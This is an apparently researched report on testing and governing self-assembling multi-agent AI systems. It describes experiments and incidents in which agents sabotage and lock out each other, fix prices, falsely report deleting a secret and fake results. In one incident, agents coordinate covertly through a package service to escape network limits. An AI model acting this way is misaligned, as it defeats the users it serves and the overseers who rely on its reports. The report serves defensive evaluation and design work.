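In Anthropic's main test of conflict, three agents running the same model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model and watched for four hours. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and passed off their own work as another agent's.

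A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all the agents agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look better than it was, because it describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, an agent locked the others out before giving back their access. In a real company the damage might already have been done by then, so a test of this kind should record the worst action in each run as well as the final state. A truce also doesn't mean that the users got what they asked for. In several runs the agents held a contest to find out which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given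 them. Some agents did ask for a human to step in, which would usually be the better ending.

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to decline as models improve but thought conflict and collusion might get worse. These results are mixed on conflict. Mythos 5 settled conflicts far more often than the older models, but agents running the strongest models often used force before they made peace, and they could do so faster.

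### Collusion

Tests for collusion often use a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item and there are 30 customers. If all three charge 15, each sells ten items and makes a profit of 50. If one drops its price to 14, it gets all 30 customers and makes 120. The others have the same reason to cut their prices, so competition should push the price down toward 10.

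Anthropic put three to eight profit-maximising agents into such a game. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Banning private messages would therefore not have stopped them.

Equal prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because honest competitors would also end up with equal prices, close to 10. The tester has to measure how much more the sellers earn than they would under competition. A common index is

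(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers together earn what a monopolist would. If the 30 customers would pay up to 20 each, a monopolist would earn 300. Three sellers that all charge 15 earn 150 between them and score 0.5.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other simulated businesses, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this big would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also dealt with other agents much more, which gave it more chances to collude.

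### Whom agents believe

A group can have compatible goals and still fail because its members trust the wrong source. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could only learn about from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and because the scouts' reports overlapped, its false reports eventually contradicted the honest ones. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, accuracy fell to 62% for agents running Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for those running Mythos 5.

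The opposite mistake is to ignore an agent that has important information. Suppose four agents have to choose between two suppliers. All four have information about the same three advantages of supplier A. Supplier B has four equally important advantages, but each agent has information about only one of them, a different one in each case. Each agent therefore counts three advantages for A and one for B, although together they have information about four for B.

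For each model, Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 problems of this type. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Some of these groups did worse than chance, since four agents voting by coin toss would produce a majority for the better option 31% of the time (a two–two split is not a majority).

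Anthropic points out that making agents more suspicious in general would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. An agent that doubts every unusual report will catch the liar, but it will also dismiss the one colleague who has the decisive fact. Anyone who changes an agent's instructions after one of these tests should therefore run the other test again.

### Comparing a group with a single agent

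A bad result from a group is hard to interpret without knowing how one agent would have done on the same task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organizations", groups of agents with assigned roles. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that American regulators had penalised. In one, a regional bank wants to grow and raise its profits, which a real lender had done by discriminating against some borrowers. The other two were software tasks, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

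With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, which Shen and colleagues define narrowly as following the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. An AI graded the consulting proposals. Human raters who didn't know whether a proposal came from an organisation or a single agent also preferred the single agents, giving them 0.72 out of 1 on average against 0.38 for the organisations. Single agents refused more jobs, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but the difference in refusals explains only about 22% of the gap in the AI's grades.

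The transcripts suggest how the rest arose. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics at all. When other agents emailed concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and then left those agents off later ones. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that would maximise misinformation, and a second agent approved it even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

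The gap depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as a group shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting jobs and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.142, because the newer model improved single agents and groups by the same amount. With OpenAI's models, Shen and colleagues found differences in only a few scenarios. A company can't tell from these results whether its own group will have the problem, but it can test a single agent and a group on its own task in the same way.

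Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler version of the same comparison in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They had six models judge moral dilemmas alone or in groups of two or three, and found the groups more willing to accept a harm that benefits a larger number of people. Such a test needs no tools or simulated company, so it could serve as an early check before a full rehearsal.

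### Inviting people to break it

Each of these experiments tests for a failure that somebody had already thought of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead invited twenty AI researchers to do whatever they liked to six agents for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines.

The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent refused to give out a social security number, but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email that contained it. Another promised to protect a researcher's secret and disabled its own email program to do so. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail server.

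Some of the failures could only happen with a second agent. A researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other's messages, and they were still doing so nine days later. Another researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that people could edit from outside. Without being asked, the agent then shared a link to the rules with a second agent, which gave the researcher a way to influence both. But contact between agents also helped when an agent that had refused a suspicious request warned another that had complied, and they agreed to be more careful.

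A tester who records only agents' decisions can miss flaws in how they reached them. Two agents received an email, supposedly from their owner, saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. They rightly rejected the email as a trick, but they checked by messaging that chat account, where an impostor would also have replied. They then treated each other's agreement as further evidence.

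A single confirmed breach shows that a breach is possible, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Their study provides less evidence about self-assembly, because people started most of the agents' actions and the agents rarely used the features that would have let them act alone.

### Choosing which arrangements to test

In all of these tests the experimenters decided who was in the group. With self-assembly, the tester has to choose from a huge number of possible arrangements. If any two of n components may or may not have a link, there are

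2^(n(n−1)/2)

ways to connect them. Five components form 10 pairs and can be linked in 1,024 ways. Ten components form 45 pairs and can be linked in about 35 trillion ways, which would take more than a million years to test at one per second. If the ten are identical copies, most of these are the same arrangement with the copies swapped around, but about 12 million different ones remain. The formula also leaves out roles, permissions and the direction of messages.

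The size of the group can matter as much as the links. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a game in which randomly paired agents each pick a word and earn a reward if they pick the same one. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the populations ranged from two agents to a million. Larger populations settled on a word more predictably, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain varied from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Single agents running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay", a reversal that a test with five agents would have missed.

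Other behaviour changes less with size. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the majority's influence stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. Both studies use artificial choices with no real consequences, so their thresholds don't carry over to working systems. The studies are still a good reason to test several sizes, such as 2, 6, 20, 60 and 200 agents if the system might use that many.

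Testers can't test every possible arrangement, so they should start with the likely ones. To find these, they can give an orchestrator a few hundred sample tasks in a closed environment and record the arrangements it builds. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, then gives the approximate chance that the next run will produce a new arrangement. It divides the number of arrangements that appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If 30 arrangements appeared only once in 200 runs, the chance is about 15%. This assumes that future tasks will resemble the samples.

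The worst plausible arrangements may never appear in such a sample, so the tester has to build them. An arrangement is plausible if the system's permissions allow it, even if no orchestrator has built it yet. The tester can start from a harm, such as a leak of customer records, and connect the components that could jointly cause it. In the earlier example, these are the support agent, the mail agent and any folder they share. The tester can then add the conditions that preceded the July attack, including an impossible task and a large budget.

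A tester can also take a likely arrangement and swap one component at a time. A system with ten positions and three candidates for each has 59,049 possible arrangements, but only 20 of them differ from the likely one in a single position. Testing these 20 shows which positions affect safety most. Swapping two components at once adds another 180 arrangements. These tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular components are combined.

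### How many runs are enough

Agents don't do the same thing every time, so even one arrangement needs many test runs. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. By the usual 95% standard, 300 clean runs therefore can't rule out a failure rate of just under 1%. A system that passed this test and runs 10,000 times a day could fail nearly 100 times a day.

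If a system completes n test runs without a failure, this rules out failure rates above about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs would therefore take about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run lasted four hours, as in Anthropic's conflict test, a company that could do 100 runs at a time would need 50 days.

This arithmetic works only if the runs are independent. Suppose the tester picks ten arrangements at random and runs each one 30 times without a failure. If some arrangements always fail and the rest never do, the repeats add nothing to the first ten observations, and up to 26% of all arrangements could still be unsafe. Similarly, a run with 45 agents is one test of the group, not 45. Testing a worst case built by hand can reveal a failure, but the formula can't give a failure rate if the system passes, because the case isn't a random sample.

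### When the test is not like the real thing

Larger samples don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, calls this a problem of validity, which is whether an assessment measures what it claims to.

Agents may recognise a test and behave differently, which would make its results less valid. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found GPT-6 Astra aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. In a group, one such agent may be enough to alert the others. If each of ten agents independently had a 41.1% chance of noticing, at least one would notice 99.5% of the time. Copies of a model aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but not below 41.1%. Testers can look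 for this by reading the agents' reasoning and comparing runs in which some agent mentioned a test with runs in which none did.

Simulated peers are another weak point. A scripted scout is useful because the tester knows when it lies, but a real liar could adapt its story to avoid contradictions. Most of Anthropic's groups were copies of one model, but it expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. A company whose agents will meet outsiders should therefore include in its tests models from other developers, with different instructions, and at least one that a person is steering.

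The tester also has to decide where the system ends, which Reid and colleagues describe as a difficult problem in itself. OpenAI's July agents used a package service as their message board. If testers had replaced this service with a simple stand-in during a rehearsal, they would have seen no message board, and the system would have looked safe.

An AI grader may miss the same problems as the agents it grades. Shen and colleagues compared their AI grader with human graders on 74 proposals and found a correlation of 0.566, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That was enough to confirm that single agents did better on average, but it would be a poor basis for approving or rejecting an individual proposal.

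Test results also go out of date. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly removed the ethics gap on two kinds of task and left it unchanged on a third, which nobody could have known without retesting. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own instructions, so they might have changed even without an update. A test report should list the version of every model, tool and set of instructions, along with the contents of the agents' memory. When one of these changes, the overseer can repeat only the tests that involve it, unless the swap tests show that it affects the whole system.

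### What system cards report

Developers publish the results of their own safety tests in system cards. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports tests of malicious uses of coding and computer-use agents, of influence campaigns that an agent runs by itself, and of resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests in its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and a week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

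OpenAI also built a test in response to the Hugging Face attack. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This improvement is relevant because the July agents started looking for one another when stuck on impossible tasks. But the test covers one model working alone, and most of the July agents joined the attack only after another agent had shown that it worked.

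Quadir writes that safety evaluations almost always cover a single agent, and that the few that cover groups use one fixed group size. Anderson adds that many current methods need further work before they can be used on groups. A system card can therefore help a company choose its components, but the company will usually have to test the system it assembles from them. Anthropic's experiments on conflict, collusion and trust are a good place to start, because a company can repeat them with its own agents, tools and instructions.

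## Setting rules for how components may combine

A test covers only the arrangements the tester builds, so a designer also needs rules that keep dangerous arrangements from forming. Permissions come first because most other rules depend on them.

### No more than the parent holds

Security engineers call the basic rule *attenuation*. An agent can pass some or all of its own permissions to a subagent but can't add any. If P₀ is the set of permissions that a person gives an orchestrator, and Pₖ is the set held by an agent k steps further down, then

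Pₖ ⊆ Pₖ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ P₀.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves in one line that if no step adds a permission, no chain of steps can. An orchestrator that can read files but not delete them therefore can't give any descendant the power to delete them.

The agents can't enforce these rules themselves. In *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), every delegation carries a credential, and a checkpoint outside the agent verifies it. The paper cites cA2A, a system whose developers ran such checks on 5,400 generated chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per step. At that rate, checking a chain of ten agents would add about two milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

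Attenuation also helps with the *confused deputy* problem, in which an agent with few permissions gets a more powerful one to act for it. Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to assume that requests from other agents are authorised. Suppose a chat agent can read orders, while a billing agent can read orders and issue refunds. A customer tricks the chat agent into requesting a refund from the billing agent. Under the design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the billing agent can use only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. The chat agent can't issue refunds, so the request fails.

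A customer who is owed a refund can't get one this way either. Delegation is often useful because the helper can do something the requester can't. The designer could let the chat agent request refunds of up to $20 and send larger requests to a person.

An agent may also be fit to use a permission but not to decide who else should have it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore suggests "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others.

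### Checking what a group can do together

Agents can still pool their permissions under attenuation. Suppose an orchestrator can read customer records and send outside mail, and it gives the first permission to one subagent and the second to another. Each subagent holds less than its parent, as the rule requires, but if the two are linked, they can leak the records just as the support and mail agents could. Attenuation guarantees only that the descendants together hold no more permissions than the orchestrator did. When agents from two owners are linked, their pooled permissions can exceed those of either orchestrator.

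The designer therefore has to check groups as well as individuals:

1. List what each agent may read, write and do.
2. Link any two agents that can exchange information, either directly or because one can write somewhere that the other can read.
3. For each set of agents connected by such links, combine all their permissions.
4. Compare the combined permissions with a list of forbidden combinations.

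As with closures, if a group passes the check, every smaller group within it also passes, so one check of 20 connected agents replaces more than a million separate checks.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a more detailed version. Influence through a shared file runs only from the writer to the reader. Parisel treats a direct message channel as two-way, because a reply can carry planted instructions back to the sender. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it is allowed to do, plus everything that the agents it can influence are allowed to do. The method also checks for agents that can influence their own approvers. For example, one agent might request a software release and supply the evidence that another agent reads before approving it. Both have only the permissions their jobs need, but the requester can influence the decision.

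For n agents with up to m permitted actions each, the method takes at most n(n − 1)m² comparisons. With 100 agents and 50 actions each, that is about 25 million, which a computer can easily do. One more agent adds only about 500,000, so the system could run the check each time an agent asks to join.

Parisel's method can miss dangerous links, however, because it ignores any whose "influence potential" falls below a threshold that the company chooses. For a shared folder, this potential depends on the distance, in the company's structure, between what one agent can write to and what the other can read. Suppose the support agent can write only to the folder and the mail agent can read only from it. The distance is zero, so any threshold above zero removes the link, even though that link is enough to leak every record. For forbidden combinations, the company should set the threshold to zero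 and accept more false alarms, since, as Parisel acknowledges, a path between two agents doesn't show that they would use it.

Separating agents also has drawbacks. Suppose ten agents can read private data and ten others can send messages outside. Separating the two groups means cutting 100 of the 190 possible links among the twenty agents. The separation still fails if any agent exchanges free text with both sides, as an orchestrator does when it starts both groups and reads their results. The company would need two orchestrators or a strict filter on what one side can report. Tasks that need both private data and outside contact, such as answering a customer's email about an order, would become slower or need a person.

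A less drastic option is to separate actions in time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Under such a rule, a team could use either permission, but once it had read a customer record, it could not send outside mail for the rest of the session. The system would have to treat all the team's members as one session. Otherwise, one member could read the record and another could send the mail.

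### One budget for the whole family

Agents with safe permissions can still do too much of what they are allowed to do. Suppose an orchestrator has a budget of 100 units and every agent starts five subagents. The table compares sharing one budget among all descendants with giving each agent its own budget of 100 units.

| Generations of subagents | Agents in total | Shared budget | Fresh budgets |
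| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| 2 | 31 | 100 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 156 | 100 | 15,600 |
| 4 | 781 | 100 | 78,100 |

The total allowed under any per-agent limit grows in the same way. If each agent may send ten outside emails, three generations of agents can send 1,560.

Agents can share a budget through a common counter, but they have to reserve units before spending them. Otherwise, 125 agents could all see that one unit is left and all spend it. Alternatively, each parent can give its subagents part of its own allowance. An orchestrator might keep 25 units and give 15 to each of five subagents. This needs no common counter, but a subagent that finishes after using three units leaves twelve idle unless it returns them.

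*Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes a form of delegation limited to a fixed number of steps. A limit on depth is a poor substitute for a budget, since a single agent would become 127,551 agents after three generations if each agent started 50 subagents.

### Identity that passes to descendants

A shared budget works only if the system can tell which agents have the same owner. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a cryptographic identity, recorded in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The same should apply to agents that other agents create. Otherwise, an agent that had spent its budget or ruined its reputation could start a copy with a clean record. For the same reason, budgets and reputations should be attached to the owner as well as the individual agent.

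Shared helpers are harder to deal with. Tomašev and colleagues extend their identity rule to agents "co-created" by other agents, but do not explain what happens if the creators have different owners. A cautious designer could record both owners and apply the stricter of their limits. Under VERA, a scheme described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a shared agent remains accessible as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation is valid, so an owner who withdraws approval can't assume that the helper has stopped.

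Software should verify the sending agent's identity before delivering a message, because the recipient may not check the signature, as apparently happened in the July case.

### Typed interfaces and new links

When two agents do need a link, the designer can restrict what passes through it. A *typed interface* accepts only a form with set fields, such as a date or an amount of money. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks an assistant for a flight to Sydney. If the assistant passes the request on as ordinary text, the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the assistant sends a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent asks for the missing details.

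Forms also limit leaks but don't eliminate them. A field that accepts only yes or no carries one bit. A nine-digit social security number needs about 30 bits, so two cooperating agents could send it in about 30 messages. With a free-text field, they could send it in one. The designer should limit the number of messages and leave out free text wherever the two sides are supposed to stay separate.

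New tools and links should be off by default. When an agent requests one, the system can repeat the pooled check on the group that would result. If the check finds no forbidden combination, software can approve the request. Otherwise, a person can decide. Each approval should cover only one version of a tool, because the tool may change later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes another scheme, ETDI, in which the provider signs each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions the tool needs. For the riskiest requests, *Overlaying Governance* allows a rule that several approvers must agree, though this adds little if the approvers are copies of one model.

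### A market with safety rules

A company can impose these rules on its own agents, but not on those of its customers and rivals. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for networks with many owners. *Market design* sets the terms on which agents deal with each other. *Baseline agent safety* admits only agents that resist manipulation, run in their own sandboxes and let authorised people interrupt them. *Monitoring* is meant to detect problems as they develop, including newly forming groups of agents. *Regulation* covers matters such as liability, insurance and concentrations of power. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one layer to be enough, and they say the combination will be robust only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

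In the market layer, agents trade inside a sandbox separated from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. They get outside data through approved gateways, and a person checks their code, payments and messages before these affect anything outside. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a few controlled openings to complete isolation, which would be safer but less practical.

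An agent's reputation determines which tasks it can take. Before a high-stakes task, it must also put down a deposit, or *stake*. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the stake goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. Suppose an agent could gain 200 by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in four. The stake then has to be at least 800 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

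Agents also pay for harm they do to others. In one example, an agent adds a mass of redundant text to a shared database, which makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The market charges a fee based on how closely new entries resemble existing, verified ones. If the fee were one cent per entry multiplied by the redundant share, adding 10,000 entries would cost $95 if they were 95% redundant and $5 if they were 5% redundant.

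Similarity is an imperfect measure of harm, because a second source that independently confirms a fact looks redundant but may be valuable. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and say that using the fee more widely would require a way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

### Fines on real agents

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence for enforced market rules. In its experiment, two language-model agents run rival firms that sell the same two products. In each round, both agents decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The agents can't talk to each other, but they can learn to divide the market, with each firm specialising in one product.

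The experiment builds on an earlier one in which each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. With that experiment's figures, firms that competed would each earn about 1,444 per round and charge about 63. If each firm made only the product it could make more cheaply, each would earn 1,800 and charge 70. Dividing the market would therefore earn each firm about 356 more per round.

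Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 trials under each of three conditions, using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. With no rules against collusion, half the trials ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. In the third condition, software monitored the market and responded to signs of collusion with a warning, then a fine, then suspension, and firms could earn back good standing. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of trials.

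Enforcement of this kind deters a purely self-interested agent if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty and Δπ is the gain from colluding. With a gain of 356 and a 50% chance of a penalty, S would have to be about 711.

The fines didn't restore full competition. Average collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 counts as moderate. The software looked for the same kind of market pattern that the researchers used to measure collusion, so both the software and the researchers could have missed agents that colluded in some other way. The agents that faced fines also received a notice in every round about their standing and the penalties, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

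*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested a wider range of rules in simulations, mostly with scripted agents. Making agents pay the full expected cost of the harm they caused lowered total welfare from 262 to −68. The average estimated chance that an accepted deal was harmful stayed at 31.5%, because such charges depend on participants changing what they do, and the scripted agents couldn't. In a companion simulation where the standard for accepting deals could adapt, the measure of harm fell by 34%.

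Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules cut welfare by 40% without improving safety. This figure does not fairly measure the rules' effect on welfare, because the strict scenario also had different payoffs and two extra agents, one opportunistic and one adversarial.

Ordinary trading may also work less well for agents than for people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put language-model agents in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. The agents' markets ended up further from the competitive outcome than human markets do.

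### Where the market could fail

Safer agents may lose business to cheaper ones. Suppose safety checks raise an agent's cost per task from $1.00 to $1.10. Tomašev and colleagues hope buyers will pay extra for certified agents, which is plausible if careless work harms the buyer, but a buyer has little reason to pay the extra ten cents if it harms somebody else. A fee on harm could offset the price difference, or the market could exclude uncertified agents. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance, which makes such a fee hard to set.

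The sandboxed market of agents also has to affect the outside world to be useful, and each channel that allows this could let something dangerous out. Tomašev and colleagues propose testing different designs, starting with narrow and easily controlled uses, which is a sensible research plan but doesn't solve the problem.

People may be unable to check every output that leaves a market of agents. If the market produces 100,000 outputs a day and 1% need a three-minute review, the reviews take 50 hours of work a day. A capable group of agents might also deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest trained overseers with better tools, and perhaps weaker AI systems that supervise stronger ones, though they say supervision by weaker systems needs more research.

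AI judges would have to decide many disputes, because a program can verify a payment but not the quality of a legal summary. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply these judges and test them strictly. This may reduce bias and tampering, but the judges could still make the same mistakes as one another, and the proposal has no specific remedy for that. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

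Agents can also collude without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues propose checking transactions for suspicious patterns and confiscating the stakes of agents that collude. The experiment with fines suggests that penalties based on market outcomes can work even when agents send no messages. But it may be hard to tell who is at fault. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which small changes to harmless-looking instructions altered how far agents raised their prices. An owner could therefore lose a stake because of wording that nobody intended to encourage collusion.

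Reputation systems that rely on customers' ratings have a similar blind spot. Baronchelli recounts a test in which Claude agents traded goods for 69 Anthropic employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. People with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did, because they couldn't see the better deals they had missed.

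Designers also have to decide how much of the rules to reveal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the whole system of penalties, which makes sense, since agents can't respond to a penalty they don't know about. But in one of the simulations by Aiersilan and Savitt, agents stayed just below the threshold for a penalty and went on causing harm. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret. A market could combine the two approaches by publishing the penalties but not the thresholds.

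### Rules and norms

Bariach and Law compare AI agents to a fleet of a hundred fishing boats. The boats receive a radio warning of whales ahead, and ninety turn back. The other ten continue and return with a full catch, so fewer may turn back next time. Law and reputation support this kind of restraint among people, but agents have few equivalents. Bariach and Law conclude that the conditions under which agents interact deserve as much investment as the alignment of individual models.

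Permissions, shared budgets and typed interfaces limit what agents can do even when they are unwilling to comply, whereas a norm set by training or instruction depends on their willingness. The failure of the written ban on collusion shows how weak an instruction can be when agents benefit from breaking it. That experiment did not test agents trained to avoid collusion, which might comply more reliably. But a developer can train only its own models, and in an open market they will interact with models from other developers.

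Infrastructure, however, can block only the routes that somebody thought of. OpenAI's network restrictions didn't stop its test agents from leaving notes for each other in a package service. An agent with a firm habit of reporting impossible tasks to a person would have had no need to leave those notes. Norms can also cover cases that are hard to define precisely, such as how closely a summary may follow a confidential document.

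A designer should therefore use infrastructure for anything exact, such as who may write to a folder, and rely on norms where an agent has to use judgement. If restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage, the norm also needs a penalty. Suppose a harbourmaster catches one in four of the boats that ignore a warning. The fine must then be worth at least four catches, so that captains who turn back aren't poorer on average than those who carry on.

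## Watching the arrangement while it runs

Rules can block only the routes a designer thought of, so somebody also has to watch the system while it runs. In a fixed pipeline, that mostly means checking each agent's work. In a self-assembling system, the overseer also has to find out which agents exist, which are in contact and what they share, all of which can change from minute to minute.

### The minimum record

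The overseer needs to know which agent started which, which agents exchanged messages, what shared resources each agent read or changed, and which permissions it used. The table shows a short record of this for the support agent and the mail agent, which have no direct channel in this case.

| Time | Agent | Event | Permission used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Orchestrator | Starts the support agent and the mail agent | Start agents |
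| 10:04 | Support agent | Reads customer records | Read records |
| 10:06 | Support agent | Writes to notes.txt | Write to shared folder |
| 10:09 | Mail agent | Reads notes.txt | Read shared folder |
| 10:11 | Mail agent | Sends an email to an outside address | Send outside mail |

To rebuild the interaction graph, software draws a point for every agent, file and tool, and an arrow for every event in the direction that information moved. It then follows the arrows forward in time. Here a route leads from the customer records through the support agent, the notes file and the mail agent to the outside address. A log of messages would not show this route, because the two agents never exchanged one. If the mail agent had read the file only at 10:03, before the support agent wrote to it, there would be no route. A route shows only that a leak was possible, so someone still has to read the file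 and the email.

*BRA-Audit* (2026) uses a finer graph, where each point is a single message, tool call or result, and an arrow means that one depends on another. An auditor inspects selected points along with whatever led up to them. Once a point passes, the next inspection starts from there, so the auditor doesn't have to reread the whole run.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can disappear and start again, copy themselves or act through proxies. If a record identifies agents only by name, a restarted agent could look like a new one, so the record should also include each agent's parent, its owner and any memory it inherited. Software outside the agents should write the record, since some of the July agents faked the results of their own actions. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log that nobody can edit unnoticed, because each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before.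 This exposes later changes to an entry but doesn't detect one that was false when it was written.

Some systems keep only transcripts. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) presents software that uses transcripts to build a graph of who talks to whom. The software then uses the graph's shape to help diagnose failures, since groups of different shapes tend to fail in different ways. But the graph may matter less than the record behind it. In *EAIR* (2026), an AI auditor examined the same 100 runs with a labelled graph, with a bare graph and with no graph. A review upheld all of its findings about planted problems, of which there were 37 with the labelled graph, 35 with the bare graph and 38 with no graph. A graph should help more in a case as large as July's, where the auditor has to decide what to read.

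### What to look for in the graph

The overseer should watch for sudden growth in the largest connected group of agents, not in the total number running. A coding assistant may start a hundred subagents during ordinary work. OpenAI itself launched all the July agents, but the number in contact with one another through the message board grew unexpectedly. Tracking the largest group won't catch harm done by a small group, such as a pair of agents that leaks a database.

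Tomašev and colleagues also want monitors to look for stable clusters with heavy internal traffic, which they call "intelligence cores". A core might be the first sign of a patchwork AGI. They would worry more if the core were also gathering resources or if the network suddenly became better at solving problems.

One way to measure stability is to find the clusters every hour and compare their members. If a cluster has 20 agents in one hour and 20 in the next, and 15 agents are in both, the overlap is 15 of the 25 distinct agents, or 60%. The measure fails when a group continues after its members are replaced, as could have happened in July, when new coordinators replaced old ones. Software should also check whether successive clusters use the same files or message board. A stable cluster is worth a closer look but doesn't prove there is a problem, since an orchestrator that works with the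 same subagents for a week would also look like a core.

The overseer should watch any member that becomes a hub, because its errors spread further. One experiment in *Corrupting Ties* (2026) linked a central agent to four outer agents. Planting a bias in the central agent made the outer agents' decisions diverge by about 27%. Planting a bias in one, two or three outer agents hardly affected the central agent's final decision, which diverged by about 13.5% only when all four had the bias. Orchestrators are hubs by design, so the overseer should look for unplanned hubs. Some of these won't be agents. The hub in July was a package service, which would not appear in a graph of agents alone.

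The clearest signal is a link between agents that are meant to be separate, because detecting it requires no statistics. The company lists the agents that should have no contact, and a single route between any two of them is enough to start an investigation. OpenAI meant all of its test agents to work alone, so one note that a second agent read would have been enough. The check can't find a channel that the record doesn't cover. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) recommends combining records from every layer of a system, from the hardware to the agents, because related anomalies can stay hidden when each team watches only its own layer.

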